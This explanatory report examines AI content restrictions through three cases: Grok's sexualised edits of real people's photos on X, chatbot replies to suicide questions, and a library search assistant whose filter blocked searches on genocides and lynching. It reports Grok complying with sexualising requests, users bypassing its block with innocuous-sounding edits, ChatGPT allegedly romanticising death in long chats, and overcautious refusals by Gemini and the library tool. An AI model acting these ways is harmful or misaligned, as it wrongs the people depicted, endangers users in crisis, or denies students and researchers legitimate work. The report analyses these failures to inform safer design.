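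The second restriction, which X announced on 14 January, did target content by stopping Grok's account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that the ban on edits applied worldwide, while X blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they were illegal.

### Two estimates of the number of images

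The higher estimate, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that period, and an AI classifier labelled 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The researchers also found 101 sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18, each checked by hand, which scales up to about 23,000.

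The definition affects the estimates far more than sampling error does. With a sample that large, chance could shift the 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures, and it could range from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
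| Images posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Realistic images of anyone in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar | Sexualised images of women |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimate | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count in the first column but not the second. The New York Times reporters also describe their figure as conservative. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and both imply that Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of sexualised images a day.

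Neither shows how many of the people pictured had objected or would have. The Center did not look at the prompts or the original photos, and it warns that it could not tell whether the subjects consented, whether there was an original photo, or whether that photo was already sexualised. But an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Nobody has counted how many were, though many certainly were, given how often users made their requests in reply to strangers.

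### The fall in January

AI Forensics has the best before-and-after measurement. In its sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. If so, X probably switched them on before announcing them, because much of the fall had happened by the day of the announcement.

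A share can fall while the total rises, so the number of images matters too. Conger and colleagues write that the limit to paying users cut the number significantly, but they give no figure. AI Forensics' findings allow a rough guess. Verified accounts, its stand-in for paying ones, made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those accounts kept their old pace and nobody new subscribed, the total fell by 78%. Combined with the drop from 53% to 10%, that would leave about 4% of the earlier number of images showing people in minimal attire. The assumptions are shaky, since some blocked users must have subscribed. Still, a very large fall fits with the Reuters reporters' observation, in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, that Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood".

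The restrictions did not necessarily cause the fall that followed them. People might have tired of a joke that Musk had helped to popularise. They might also have been responding to his warning on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, or to the investigations that several governments had opened. No comparable platform went through the same outcry without restricting its tool, so there is no baseline for comparison. The two restrictions also came only five days apart, so the daily numbers cannot be used to separate their effects.

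Repeating the same request before and after the restrictions gives better evidence of their effect. In early January, Grok edited images to put women in bikinis when users asked. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction it largely ignored such requests, though it still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Fading interest could explain fewer requests, but not why Grok stopped fulfilling most of them. The block therefore stopped some edits, but how much of the overall fall it caused is unknown.

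### What still got through in February and March

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured what Grok's public account was still producing a month later. They sampled about 2 million conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still retrievable for 50,041. An AI model that reads both text and images flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

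The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%, and confirmed cases appeared throughout the period. All the data come from after both restrictions, so they cannot show whether either one reduced the abuse. This 3% and the 53% from December measure different things. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where Grok fulfilled an explicit request to sexualise a real person. Their stricter definition would also have given a lower figure for December, though by an unknown amount.

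The study is more useful on how users got past the block. About 60% of the confirmed cases involved making clothes more revealing, and 54% involved a change into a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit, with some cases counted in more than one category. Only 5% involved swapping clothes for swimwear, the request that had made Grok notorious. The researchers counted only requests that succeeded, so the swimwear figure could be low because the block on bikinis was working, but they can't confirm this without matching figures for January.

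Many of the successful requests sound innocent when read alone. Users asked Grok to open two shirt buttons, make a dress transparent, or copy a costume from a second photo. A filter for explicit words will miss these requests. Fontana and colleagues therefore want platforms to check the request, the source photos and the result together before anything appears in public.

They also found that a few users were responsible for much of the abuse. Of the 839 users with a confirmed case, the 170 with more than one accounted for 56% of all cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. Suspending repeat offenders could therefore prevent much of the remaining abuse without making the filter stricter for everyone else.

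### Whether the activity moved elsewhere

Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website. After X announced the curbs, nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot by uploading photos of themselves and asking for sexualised versions (*Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). According to the Ukrainian site dev.ua, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, including 17 after the reporters had said that the pictures would be used to humiliate the person shown.

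Blocked users could therefore have moved to Grok's website, but that doesn't establish how many did. AI Forensics and Wired had already reported on 7 January, before either restriction, that people were using the website to make pornography far more explicit than anything on X. Similar material found there later shows that the problem persisted, but doesn't prove that users moved there. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired could still find dozens of sexual deepfakes on the site in June 2026. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued several of Musk's companies. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports Virginia's allegations that users could still make these images through the app and website, and that the limit to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". The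 companies had not responded to a request for comment.

Users could also have turned to specialised "nudifying" sites. If a tenth of Grok's output had moved to the five sites in Oh's count, their volume would have more than doubled, but she measured only one day, so her figures cannot show whether it did. Determined users are hard to stop. Fontana and colleagues cite research which found that a new American law had not suppressed activity on three deepfake forums. People who used Grok because it took only one reply may be less persistent. Four-fifths of the users with confirmed cases in February and March had only one such case.

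Even if every user moved to the private app, the harm would change. Fontana and colleagues point out that making such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, users could do all four with a single public reply. In the private app, they have to publish the image separately, and some will not bother. This would not much reassure AI Forensics, which wants governments to criminalise making these images whether or not anyone distributes them.

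### Why the case for a block is strong

The harm is done as soon as Grok posts the edited picture under a woman's own photo. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people affected by image-based sexual abuse, who described immediate distress, isolation and a rupture in their social lives.

Removing images after they are posted is a poor substitute for blocking them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image stayed available at its direct address. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Over three weeks, complaints about non-consensual nudity led to no removals, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly.

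Blocking these edits withholds almost no knowledge, because a fabricated picture of a real woman in her underwear contains no information about her. It does limit some convenience and expression. Because a filter cannot detect consent, it will stop a swimwear seller from editing a model's photo or an adult from altering a picture of themselves. It also stops some political mockery. Donald Trump appeared in 20 of the confirmed conversations, and a satirist could defend at least some pictures of a president in a bunny costume, though satirists have plenty of other ways to mock a president.

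Even a clumsy filter may be worth having here, because it would do little harm to legitimate use. If X had blocked everything that the model in the Delft study flagged, 1,117 of the 2,643 blocks (42%) would have been mistakes by the reviewer's judgement. Those mistakes would have blocked about 2% of harmless picture requests, whereas that many in an archive of genocide documents could seriously damage research.

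The same reasoning applies to telling a model to give users the benefit of the doubt. In its lawsuit, OPB reports, Virginia objects that Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent". That instruction is sensible when a history teacher asks about genocide, but when a user asks for a picture of a stranger undressed, intent hardly matters, because the picture wrongs her even if the user means it as a joke.

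### The cost to researchers

People who study this kind of abuse lose little when a filter works. The Reuters reporters tested Grok with their own photos, and a refusal would have been as informative to them as a picture. Filters also didn't stop researchers from using AI to sort the images. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to estimate the ages of the people shown, according to its first report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Delft team ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

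Access to data is the bigger obstacle, and X could remove it without loosening any filter. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data in late 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request it, but X declined. They created ten accounts to collect their sample, and concede that this probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked work on such images by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group.

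A block that covers only Grok's public account makes abuse harder for researchers to measure. They could count Grok's images in January because Grok posted them publicly. If users then moved to the app, the abuse continued out of sight, and the public numbers fell just as they would have if it had stopped. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok in January, most of them containing nudity or sexual activity, but outsiders cannot tell how many more there were.

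## How chatbots handle questions about suicide

Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide may be in danger and may also need the answer, whereas blocking Grok's edited photographs protected people other than the user and withheld almost no knowledge. The question could also come from a nurse, a sociology student, or a father trying to understand his daughter's death. Often the chatbot has little more than the wording to tell these users apart.

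### Thirty questions and three chatbots

Ryan McBain of RAND and ten colleagues tested how well chatbots' caution matches clinicians' judgement. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes their study, which appeared in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide, covering statistics, policy, getting help and methods. Thirteen mental health clinicians rated the risk that someone could use a direct answer to each question to harm themselves, and the researchers used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each. Two researchers coded the 9,000 replies as direct if they contained specific information on the question, and as indirect if they were deflections, generalities or refusals.

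| Clinicians' rating of the question | Direct answers from ChatGPT | From Claude | From Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High risk | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT answered low-risk questions directly 73% of the time, slightly less often than high-risk ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Between the two extremes of risk, then, the clinicians' ratings barely predicted whether ChatGPT would answer directly. It often answered questions about how lethal different methods are, which worried the researchers most. Yet it tended not to answer directly when asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT needed to distinguish better between such questions, because more caution across the board would have reduced the first error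 but worsened the second.

Gemini was the most cautious of the three. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reports that, after statistical adjustment, Gemini's odds of giving a direct answer were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, while Claude's were about double ChatGPT's. Some of Gemini's caution protected nobody, such as when it would not say which US state has the highest suicide rate. Health agencies publish that information, and it gives a person in crisis no means of self-harm.

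These results describe models from October 2024. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* explains that the researchers accessed them through cloud providers, so users of the ordinary apps may have seen different replies. Indirect replies were not necessarily bad. Many encouraged the user to call a hotline or talk to a friend, though ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988, the current US crisis line. The researchers suspected that single words such as "firearm" triggered some refusals, whatever the question was about.

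A June 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found much the same pattern in four studies, including McBain's. Chatbots did adequately at the extremes of risk but failed at the levels in between, where they were sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. In one of the other studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran in a set of case descriptions, however acute the case, so its recommendations could not help a clinician tell more acute cases from less acute ones.

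### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI can see what people type to ChatGPT, which outside testers cannot. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by the following February. If the share held steady, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. The estimate does not imply that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, since many people in distress will mention it to whatever they are already using.

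Because such conversations are so rare, the people who get extra caution unnecessarily could outnumber those who need it. A filter can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones for the same reason. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that useful detection requires tolerating some false positives.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with the model update it described that October. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from, and others rated its answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and it calls an answer "undesired" if it does not fully comply with them.

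| Measure for suicide and self-harm | Earlier model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate of undesired answers in real use | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% lower |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 answers in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | Compliant answers rose from 77% to 91% |

In the automated test, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about three-fifths, so the three measures roughly agree. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use.

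The clinicians who judged the answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Their disagreement probably doesn't account for falls this large, but it does mean that a competent psychiatrist would have accepted a fair number of the "undesired" answers. More importantly, OpenAI didn't report how often the new model deflected legitimate questions, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from general caution.

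Users also may not know when the extra caution applies to them. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which the system could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive conversation. His statement, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when asked, so a student who noticed the answers becoming vaguer would have to think to ask.

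### Long conversations and *Raine v. OpenAI*

McBain's team sent single questions, but people in distress may talk to a chatbot for months. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admits that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its filters had missed some content because the classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

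OpenAI published this on 26 August 2025, the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their son Adam. He was 16 when he died by suicide that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court answer that November, it said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also blamed misuse of the product and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* recounts.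 OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without necessary context. The company first filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The two accounts are partly compatible. ChatGPT could have recommended help over 100 times and still given harmful replies in between, the kind of breakdown OpenAI had described in August. If so, the number of referrals is a poor measure of how well the system protected him. The appeal to the terms of use may matter legally, but it is weak evidence that he was protected, because a contract is unlikely to deter a teenager in crisis.

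No verdict has settled the dispute. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, with Judge Ethan Schulman presiding in San Francisco. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. In a similar suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected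 the chatbot's output.

One recent case shows that a list of forbidden facts would help little. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it romanticised death and kept talking after he said he was suicidal. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Those are ordinary words in a course on ancient ethics. A filter that blocked discussion of Stoic views on death would also block students of Seneca, and it might still miss what the family says went wrong, which is how ChatGPT treated him over time.

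The lawsuits may push companies towards refusing more, because a family can sue over a harmful answer but hardly anyone will sue over a withheld suicide statistic. Many of the complaints, though, concern how chatbots interact with users rather than the information they provide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026 object to the models' sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) and their imitation of human emotion. OpenAI could change both without refusing any factual questions.

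OpenAI has since tried to make ChatGPT take more account of context. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. In tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

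The company also checked for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for people with unrelated requests, such as planning a holiday, but less informative about bereaved parents or crisis counsellors, because their ordinary conversations contain the signals that the summaries record.

### From better answers to fewer deaths

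All of these figures measure the model's behaviour. A 65% fall in undesired answers is good evidence that ChatGPT now replies more as OpenAI and its clinicians want, but it does not show whether deaths or injuries fell. The effect on people depends on how often a bad answer changes what someone does, whether a better one leads them to call anybody, and where they go if the chatbot declines to answer.

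Better tests of chatbots' behaviour will not show whether their replies save lives. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) examined VERA-MH, an open-source test that rates chatbots on simulated conversations about suicide. Clinicians using its scoring guide reached an agreement score of 0.77, above the 0.70 researchers usually want, and an automated judge's ratings mostly matched theirs. VERA-MH is therefore a credible measure of whether a reply meets clinical standards, but because its conversations are simulated, it provides no data on what happens to real users.

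A randomised trial could measure how a safeguard affects people. Companies could release an update in stages and choose at random which consenting users receive it first. Researchers would then use health records to compare deaths and hospital visits for self-harm between the groups. Everyone would eventually get the update, since withholding a safeguard that probably helps would be hard to defend.

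The trial would have to be large. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of participants would attempt suicide during the study and that the new model cut this to 0.8%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If deaths occurred at a tenth of those rates, they would need about 350,000 in each group. A small clinic could not run a study of this size, but a company with over a million relevant users a week perhaps could. Linking chats to medical records would need strong privacy protection, and people in crisis may be the least likely to consent.

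The same design could test refusals. For low-risk questions, one group could receive only a referral and another both an answer and a referral. If the second group sought help just as often and came to no more harm, withholding the answer would have had no benefit. Researchers should also ask what people did after a refusal, because OpenAI's data doesn't show whether someone who stopped typing called a hotline or moved to a less careful chatbot.

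### What a refusal costs and what a referral can do

Until someone runs such a trial, any judgment of the balance has to rest on what each kind of user stands to lose. People looking for help lose most when a chatbot will not name any resources, because they get neither information nor protection. Bereaved relatives often want to know how a death happened and whether anyone could have prevented it. Their questions can sound like those of a person at risk, and a stock reply may leave them feeling under suspicion. Clinicians can usually turn to a colleague or a reference work. Researchers can find published statistics elsewhere, but may need the chatbot's help to sort interviews with people who survived a suicide attempt.

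The case for referral is that someone in danger may need a person more than information. A trained counsellor can ask follow-up questions, notice hesitation and arrange for someone to come. *Our commitment to community safety* says OpenAI aims to avoid helping with harmful acts, calm the situation and guide people to real-world support. Suicidal crises also often pass, so a delay can save a life even if the withheld information is available elsewhere. Defenders of safeguards therefore have a better answer here than on most subjects to the objection that people can look the information up. Having to open a reference book delays a toxicologist by a few minutes, but the same delay may matter far more to someone in crisis.

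That reasoning supports withholding details of methods, but not a state's suicide rate, a list of warning signs or the name of a support group, because the chatbot can give these along with a crisis number.

Referrals also have limits. The Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) describes a shortage of treatment, so advice to see a professional may lead to a waiting list. Some users will already have called the hotline. Others turned to a chatbot because they could not face talking to a person, and they may stop talking altogether if it immediately refers them elsewhere. McBain told Fortune (2025) that chatbots sit in a "gray zone" between treatment, advice and companionship. A company that wants its chatbot to be a good companion can hardly claim that it only provides information when a user is in trouble.

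When a question carries intermediate risk, a chatbot can ask why the user wants to know, but the user can lie. In one test in *Beyond Simulations*, a 2026 study of mental health chatbots, researchers follow up each prompt on self-harm, eating disorders or drug use by claiming that it is for a presentation. They treat this as an attempt to get round the safeguards. It may well be one, but a student who really is preparing a presentation would send the same message.

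A user's earlier messages are harder to fake than a stated purpose, which is a good reason for OpenAI to consider context. But context will not always distinguish people at risk from people with other reasons to ask. A father who has written to ChatGPT about his grief for weeks may resemble a person at risk. He may in fact be at risk and also have a right to understand how his daughter died.

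## The library search tool that blocked historical topics

In March 2025 Ex Libris, a library software company owned by Clarivate, launched an AI research assistant for Summon, which university libraries use to search books and journals. Within a week, people who searched for "Tulsa race riot" or "Tulsa race massacre" got errors. In 1921 a white mob in Tulsa, Oklahoma, killed Black residents and burned down their district, and historians have written about the attack at length. Hardly anyone is at risk when a student looks up a massacre from a century ago, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about suicide may be in danger.

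According to the launch announcement, republished by Library Learning Space (2025), the assistant would offer only material vetted by libraries and Ex Libris. Primo, the company's other search system, had included a similar assistant since September 2024. Later in 2025, Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler (2025) reported more than 600 institutions with access and over 90,000 searches a week in *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistant*.

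### Why no search ran

An ordinary catalogue search compares the words a person types with an index. The assistant puts a language model in front of the index. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* gives the steps:

1. The language model turns the user's question into several search phrases joined by "OR".
2. The system looks these up in the Central Discovery Index, Ex Libris' database of scholarly records.
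3. It re-ranks up to 30 of the top results and picks the five that best fit the question.
4. The model writes an overview based on the abstracts of those five.

Clarivate uses the model through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service, whose general-purpose filter scores each prompt before the model receives it. If the filter blocks a question, the assistant never searches the index. The ordinary search box can still find the books and articles in the catalogue, but the assistant displays only "We couldn't generate an answer for your question."

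A search that passes this check could still fail at the fourth step, when the model receives the abstracts as part of a new prompt. According to D365 Hub's *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio*, the filter covers both prompts and answers by default, and abstracts of work on lynching will describe killings.

Historians usually name an atrocity after the act and its victims or location, as in "Armenian genocide" or "Tulsa race massacre". A threat or a call to violence contains much the same information. In a longer text, the surrounding words distinguish the two, but people searching a library tend to type only the topic. The query "Lynching in the United States" contains a violent noun and a country, but nothing to show a classifier that the searcher wants history.

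### Singley's audit

Jay Singley manages document delivery and the circulation desk at the North Carolina School of Science and Mathematics, whose academic library serves high school students. After the first error reports, Singley switched on the assistant in a test version of Summon that students could not see, and tried other "controversial" topics. Matthew Reidsma uses a similar approach to audit library search systems for hidden bias. *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* (Singley, 2025) lists 13 more searches that failed in March and April. Five were about genocides, three about lynching and three about COVID-19. The other two were "Gaza war" and "january 6".

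The method needs no access to the filter, so any library with the assistant could repeat it. Other librarians had already confirmed the Tulsa errors with their own searches. But Singley published only the failures, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many searches worked. The list also can't establish Singley's broader claim that such tools worsen the suppression of minority groups. That would require matched searches, such as searches for similarly violent events with different victims.

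A single failed search also doesn't prove that a topic always fails. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, reported on Microsoft's support forum that the same incident report had set off Azure's self-harm filter about 60% of the time, but later passed with no change to the report or the settings.

Some of Singley's errors may have had nothing to do with content. According to a 2026 version of Ex Libris' Primo guide, a question must have at least two words, ten characters and enough context to process. One that falls short gets the same error message as a blocked search. Five of the 13 searches would break the length rule: "lynching", "covid", "COVID-19", "january 6" and "Gaza war". It is unclear whether the rule applied to Summon in spring 2025. If it did, it would help explain why COVID-19 was on the list, since none of Azure's four harm categories covers disease. "Covid data"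 just meets the length rule but may have lacked context. The other seven searches, including "Rwandan genocide" and "lynching in the united states", are long enough, as are both Tulsa searches, whose errors Ex Libris attributed to a safeguard.

Singley also looked up the directors of *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers. Most of the names produced the error, and one produced a partial and inaccurate answer. Singley asked whether the filter was to blame or the index had little about the film. The second explanation is plausible because the assistant excludes news content, where much of the writing about a recent film appears. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Summon Research Assistant* says it also excludes everything from several large providers, including Elsevier and JSTOR. These exclusions have nothing to do with safety, but for many historians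 the absence of JSTOR, a major archive of humanities journals, could matter more than the filter.

### From rephrasing to new settings

Ex Libris first told librarians that the Tulsa errors came from its AI provider's safeguard policies, which the Summon and Primo applications did not control. It advised users to try other wording, such as "tulsa black wall street", which uses the district's nickname and does not mention the killing.

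This advice helps only people who already know some of the history. A student who has just read the term "Tulsa race massacre" in a textbook may never have heard the nickname, and it is hard to think of a phrase for lynching that leaves out the violence. Librarians asked who the provider was, which topics it blocked and whether libraries could change the settings. Singley wrote that they had received no comprehensive answer.

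In late July the librarian Aaron Tay, who had first assumed that the model itself was refusing, traced the problem to Azure OpenAI's filter, according to a librarian's post republished as Nasni Consultants' *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*. Tay suggested that cloud filters are probably stricter than a model's own training because they serve risk-averse companies, whereas a model that refuses too much loses users. He argued that a filter made for chatbot conversations undermines academic search, which often has to deal with the subjects it blocks. On his blog, *Aaron Tay's Musings about librarianship*, he disclosed that he sat on Clarivate's AI advisory council but was writing in a personal capacity.

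The librarian who summarised Tay's post checked other products and found that ProQuest One Business, EBSCO's Academic Search Complete and the research tool Scite did not have the problem. Microsoft's own Copilot Chat also discussed all the topics. These checks were informal, but they suggest that the blocking came from a choice of settings rather than being unavoidable with a language model.

Ex Libris' first reply was therefore misleading at best. The search applications may have had no control over the filter, but Azure's customers do. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* presents the severity scores as a way for businesses to tailor what they block. On 17 September, Clarivate wrote that it had adjusted its settings and that searches on genocide and civil rights history now returned results, while requests for instructions on building weapons remained blocked. McKissock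 (2025), in *When AI Shadowbans Research*, had already described the problem as resolved on 8 September, about six months after the first reports.

Clarivate said its original settings, from May 2024, suited the "initial needs" of its tools and that the filters proved over-sensitive as more people used them. But growing use only means that more people run into a filter's mistakes, not that the filter has become more sensitive. Clarivate more convincingly attributes the slow repair to the AI platform its academic tools share. It checks each change across those tools and introduces it gradually.

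The company didn't publish the new settings, the searches it tested or the share that now succeed. Blocking only high-severity text, the obvious change, would not end false refusals. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, reported on Microsoft's forum that the filter still blocked a prompt at that setting, even after Bell's team had removed everything anyone might misread.

### Retests since the change

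Winona State University in Minnesota tried five searches in Primo on 24 September 2025, a week after Clarivate's account. Three of them also appear in Singley's audit. The university's *Research Assistant Tool in Primo* lists the results.

| Search | Singley, March–April 2025 | Winona State University, September 2025 | Meets the length rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| genocide in Palestine | Error | Summary | Yes |
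| Gaza war | Error | Error | No |
| COVID-19 | Error | Error | No |
| War in Gaza | Not listed | Summary | Yes |
| How many people have died of COVID 19? | Not listed | Summary | Yes |

The length rule accounts for all five results, including the two remaining errors that might otherwise be attributed to the filter. "War in Gaza" and "Gaza war" are equally sensitive, but the first is three characters longer. The retest therefore supports Clarivate's claim that the change worked, although only one search went from failing to succeeding, and it ran in Summon the first time and in Primo the second.

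Nobody appears to have published a repeat of all 15 of Singley's searches. Later evaluations have focused on other questions. For example, IGeLU's *The Pearl in the Shell* (2026) describes a Swiss library consortium's comparison of Primo's search tools on bias, authority, currency, relevance and availability. A librarian could rerun the 15 searches in an afternoon, adding a few longer phrasings to distinguish the filter's effects from those of the length rule.

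### Whether students abandoned their topics

Singley is nearly certain that a student who got the error for "Tulsa race massacre" would switch topics, probably without telling anyone. Singley writes that these students take the message to mean "your topic is not worthy of pursuing—change it."

This prediction comes from an experienced librarian who knows the students, and the mechanism is plausible. The message gives no reason, so a student can't tell whether the cause was a banned word, a question that was too short, or a subject nobody has studied. A student with an essay due may find it easier to change subjects than to investigate. The timing of the complaints also loosely fits the prediction. Primo's assistant had been running for six months when the Summon reports began, and if it used the same filter settings, some of its users had presumably already seen the error. They may have kept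 quiet or complained somewhere that Singley doesn't mention.

None of this measures how many students gave up. Singley ran the audit where students could not see it, so it recorded failed searches but not students' reactions. Students who got the error could also have used the ordinary search box. In Primo, one way to open the assistant is a button beside a list of ordinary results, so some users would already have had sources in front of them.

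Ordinary search may also be a good substitute for the Primo assistant. Librarians at Washington State University Libraries compared the assistant's results with those from searches that librarians had written, and found no appreciable difference in the number of relevant sources. A student who switched to the ordinary search box might therefore have lost little, although most students write worse searches than librarians do. A student who took the error to mean that there was nothing to find would have lost much more.

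Clarivate could measure this by counting how often users searched the ordinary catalogue for the same topic within, say, an hour of a blocked search, and how often they moved to another subject. It would need a comparison group, such as people who received an answer on a similar topic, because students change topics for many reasons. Libraries would struggle to do this themselves because the user actions that Ex Libris lists in its analytics for them include running a search, trying again and clicking thumbs down, but not receiving an error.

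Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler describe plans to add natural-language search to Primo's main search bar, which is currently a separate way to search. If those queries went through a similar filter, a student whose search was blocked would have fewer other places to look.

### What the filter could have prevented

The same records were available through the ordinary search, so blocking a search for "Armenian genocide" did not keep dangerous material from anyone. The filter could only prevent harm that the language model might add, either by summarising the sources or by writing something else.

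The summaries draw on five abstracts, and abstracts of history articles offer little to someone planning violence. A filter is easier to justify in chemistry or microbiology, where picking five useful papers from thousands could save an attacker some work. There is also some case for caution about suicide methods, particularly in a library that serves teenagers.

A more serious concern is that a user might get around Clarivate's instruction to the model to rely only on scholarly sources, and have the library's assistant write threats or explain how to build a weapon. A filter provides a second barrier if the instruction fails. Clarivate calls filters imperfect but essential, and says that every company building on language models faces regulatory requirements and an ethical duty to prevent harm. A school would reasonably expect some protection of this kind.

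That is a good argument for having a filter, but a weak one for blocking neutral references to genocide. Clarivate says that restricting the model to scholarly sources significantly reduces the risk of problematic content, so a filter is needed less than it would be in an open-ended chatbot. The Primo assistant also requires users to log in by default, caps questions at 250 characters and limits daily searches, which makes it harder to abuse. If Clarivate's report of its new settings is accurate, the company could unblock the history searches and still stop requests for weapons instructions, so the stricter setting had been obstructing historians for little or no extra protection.

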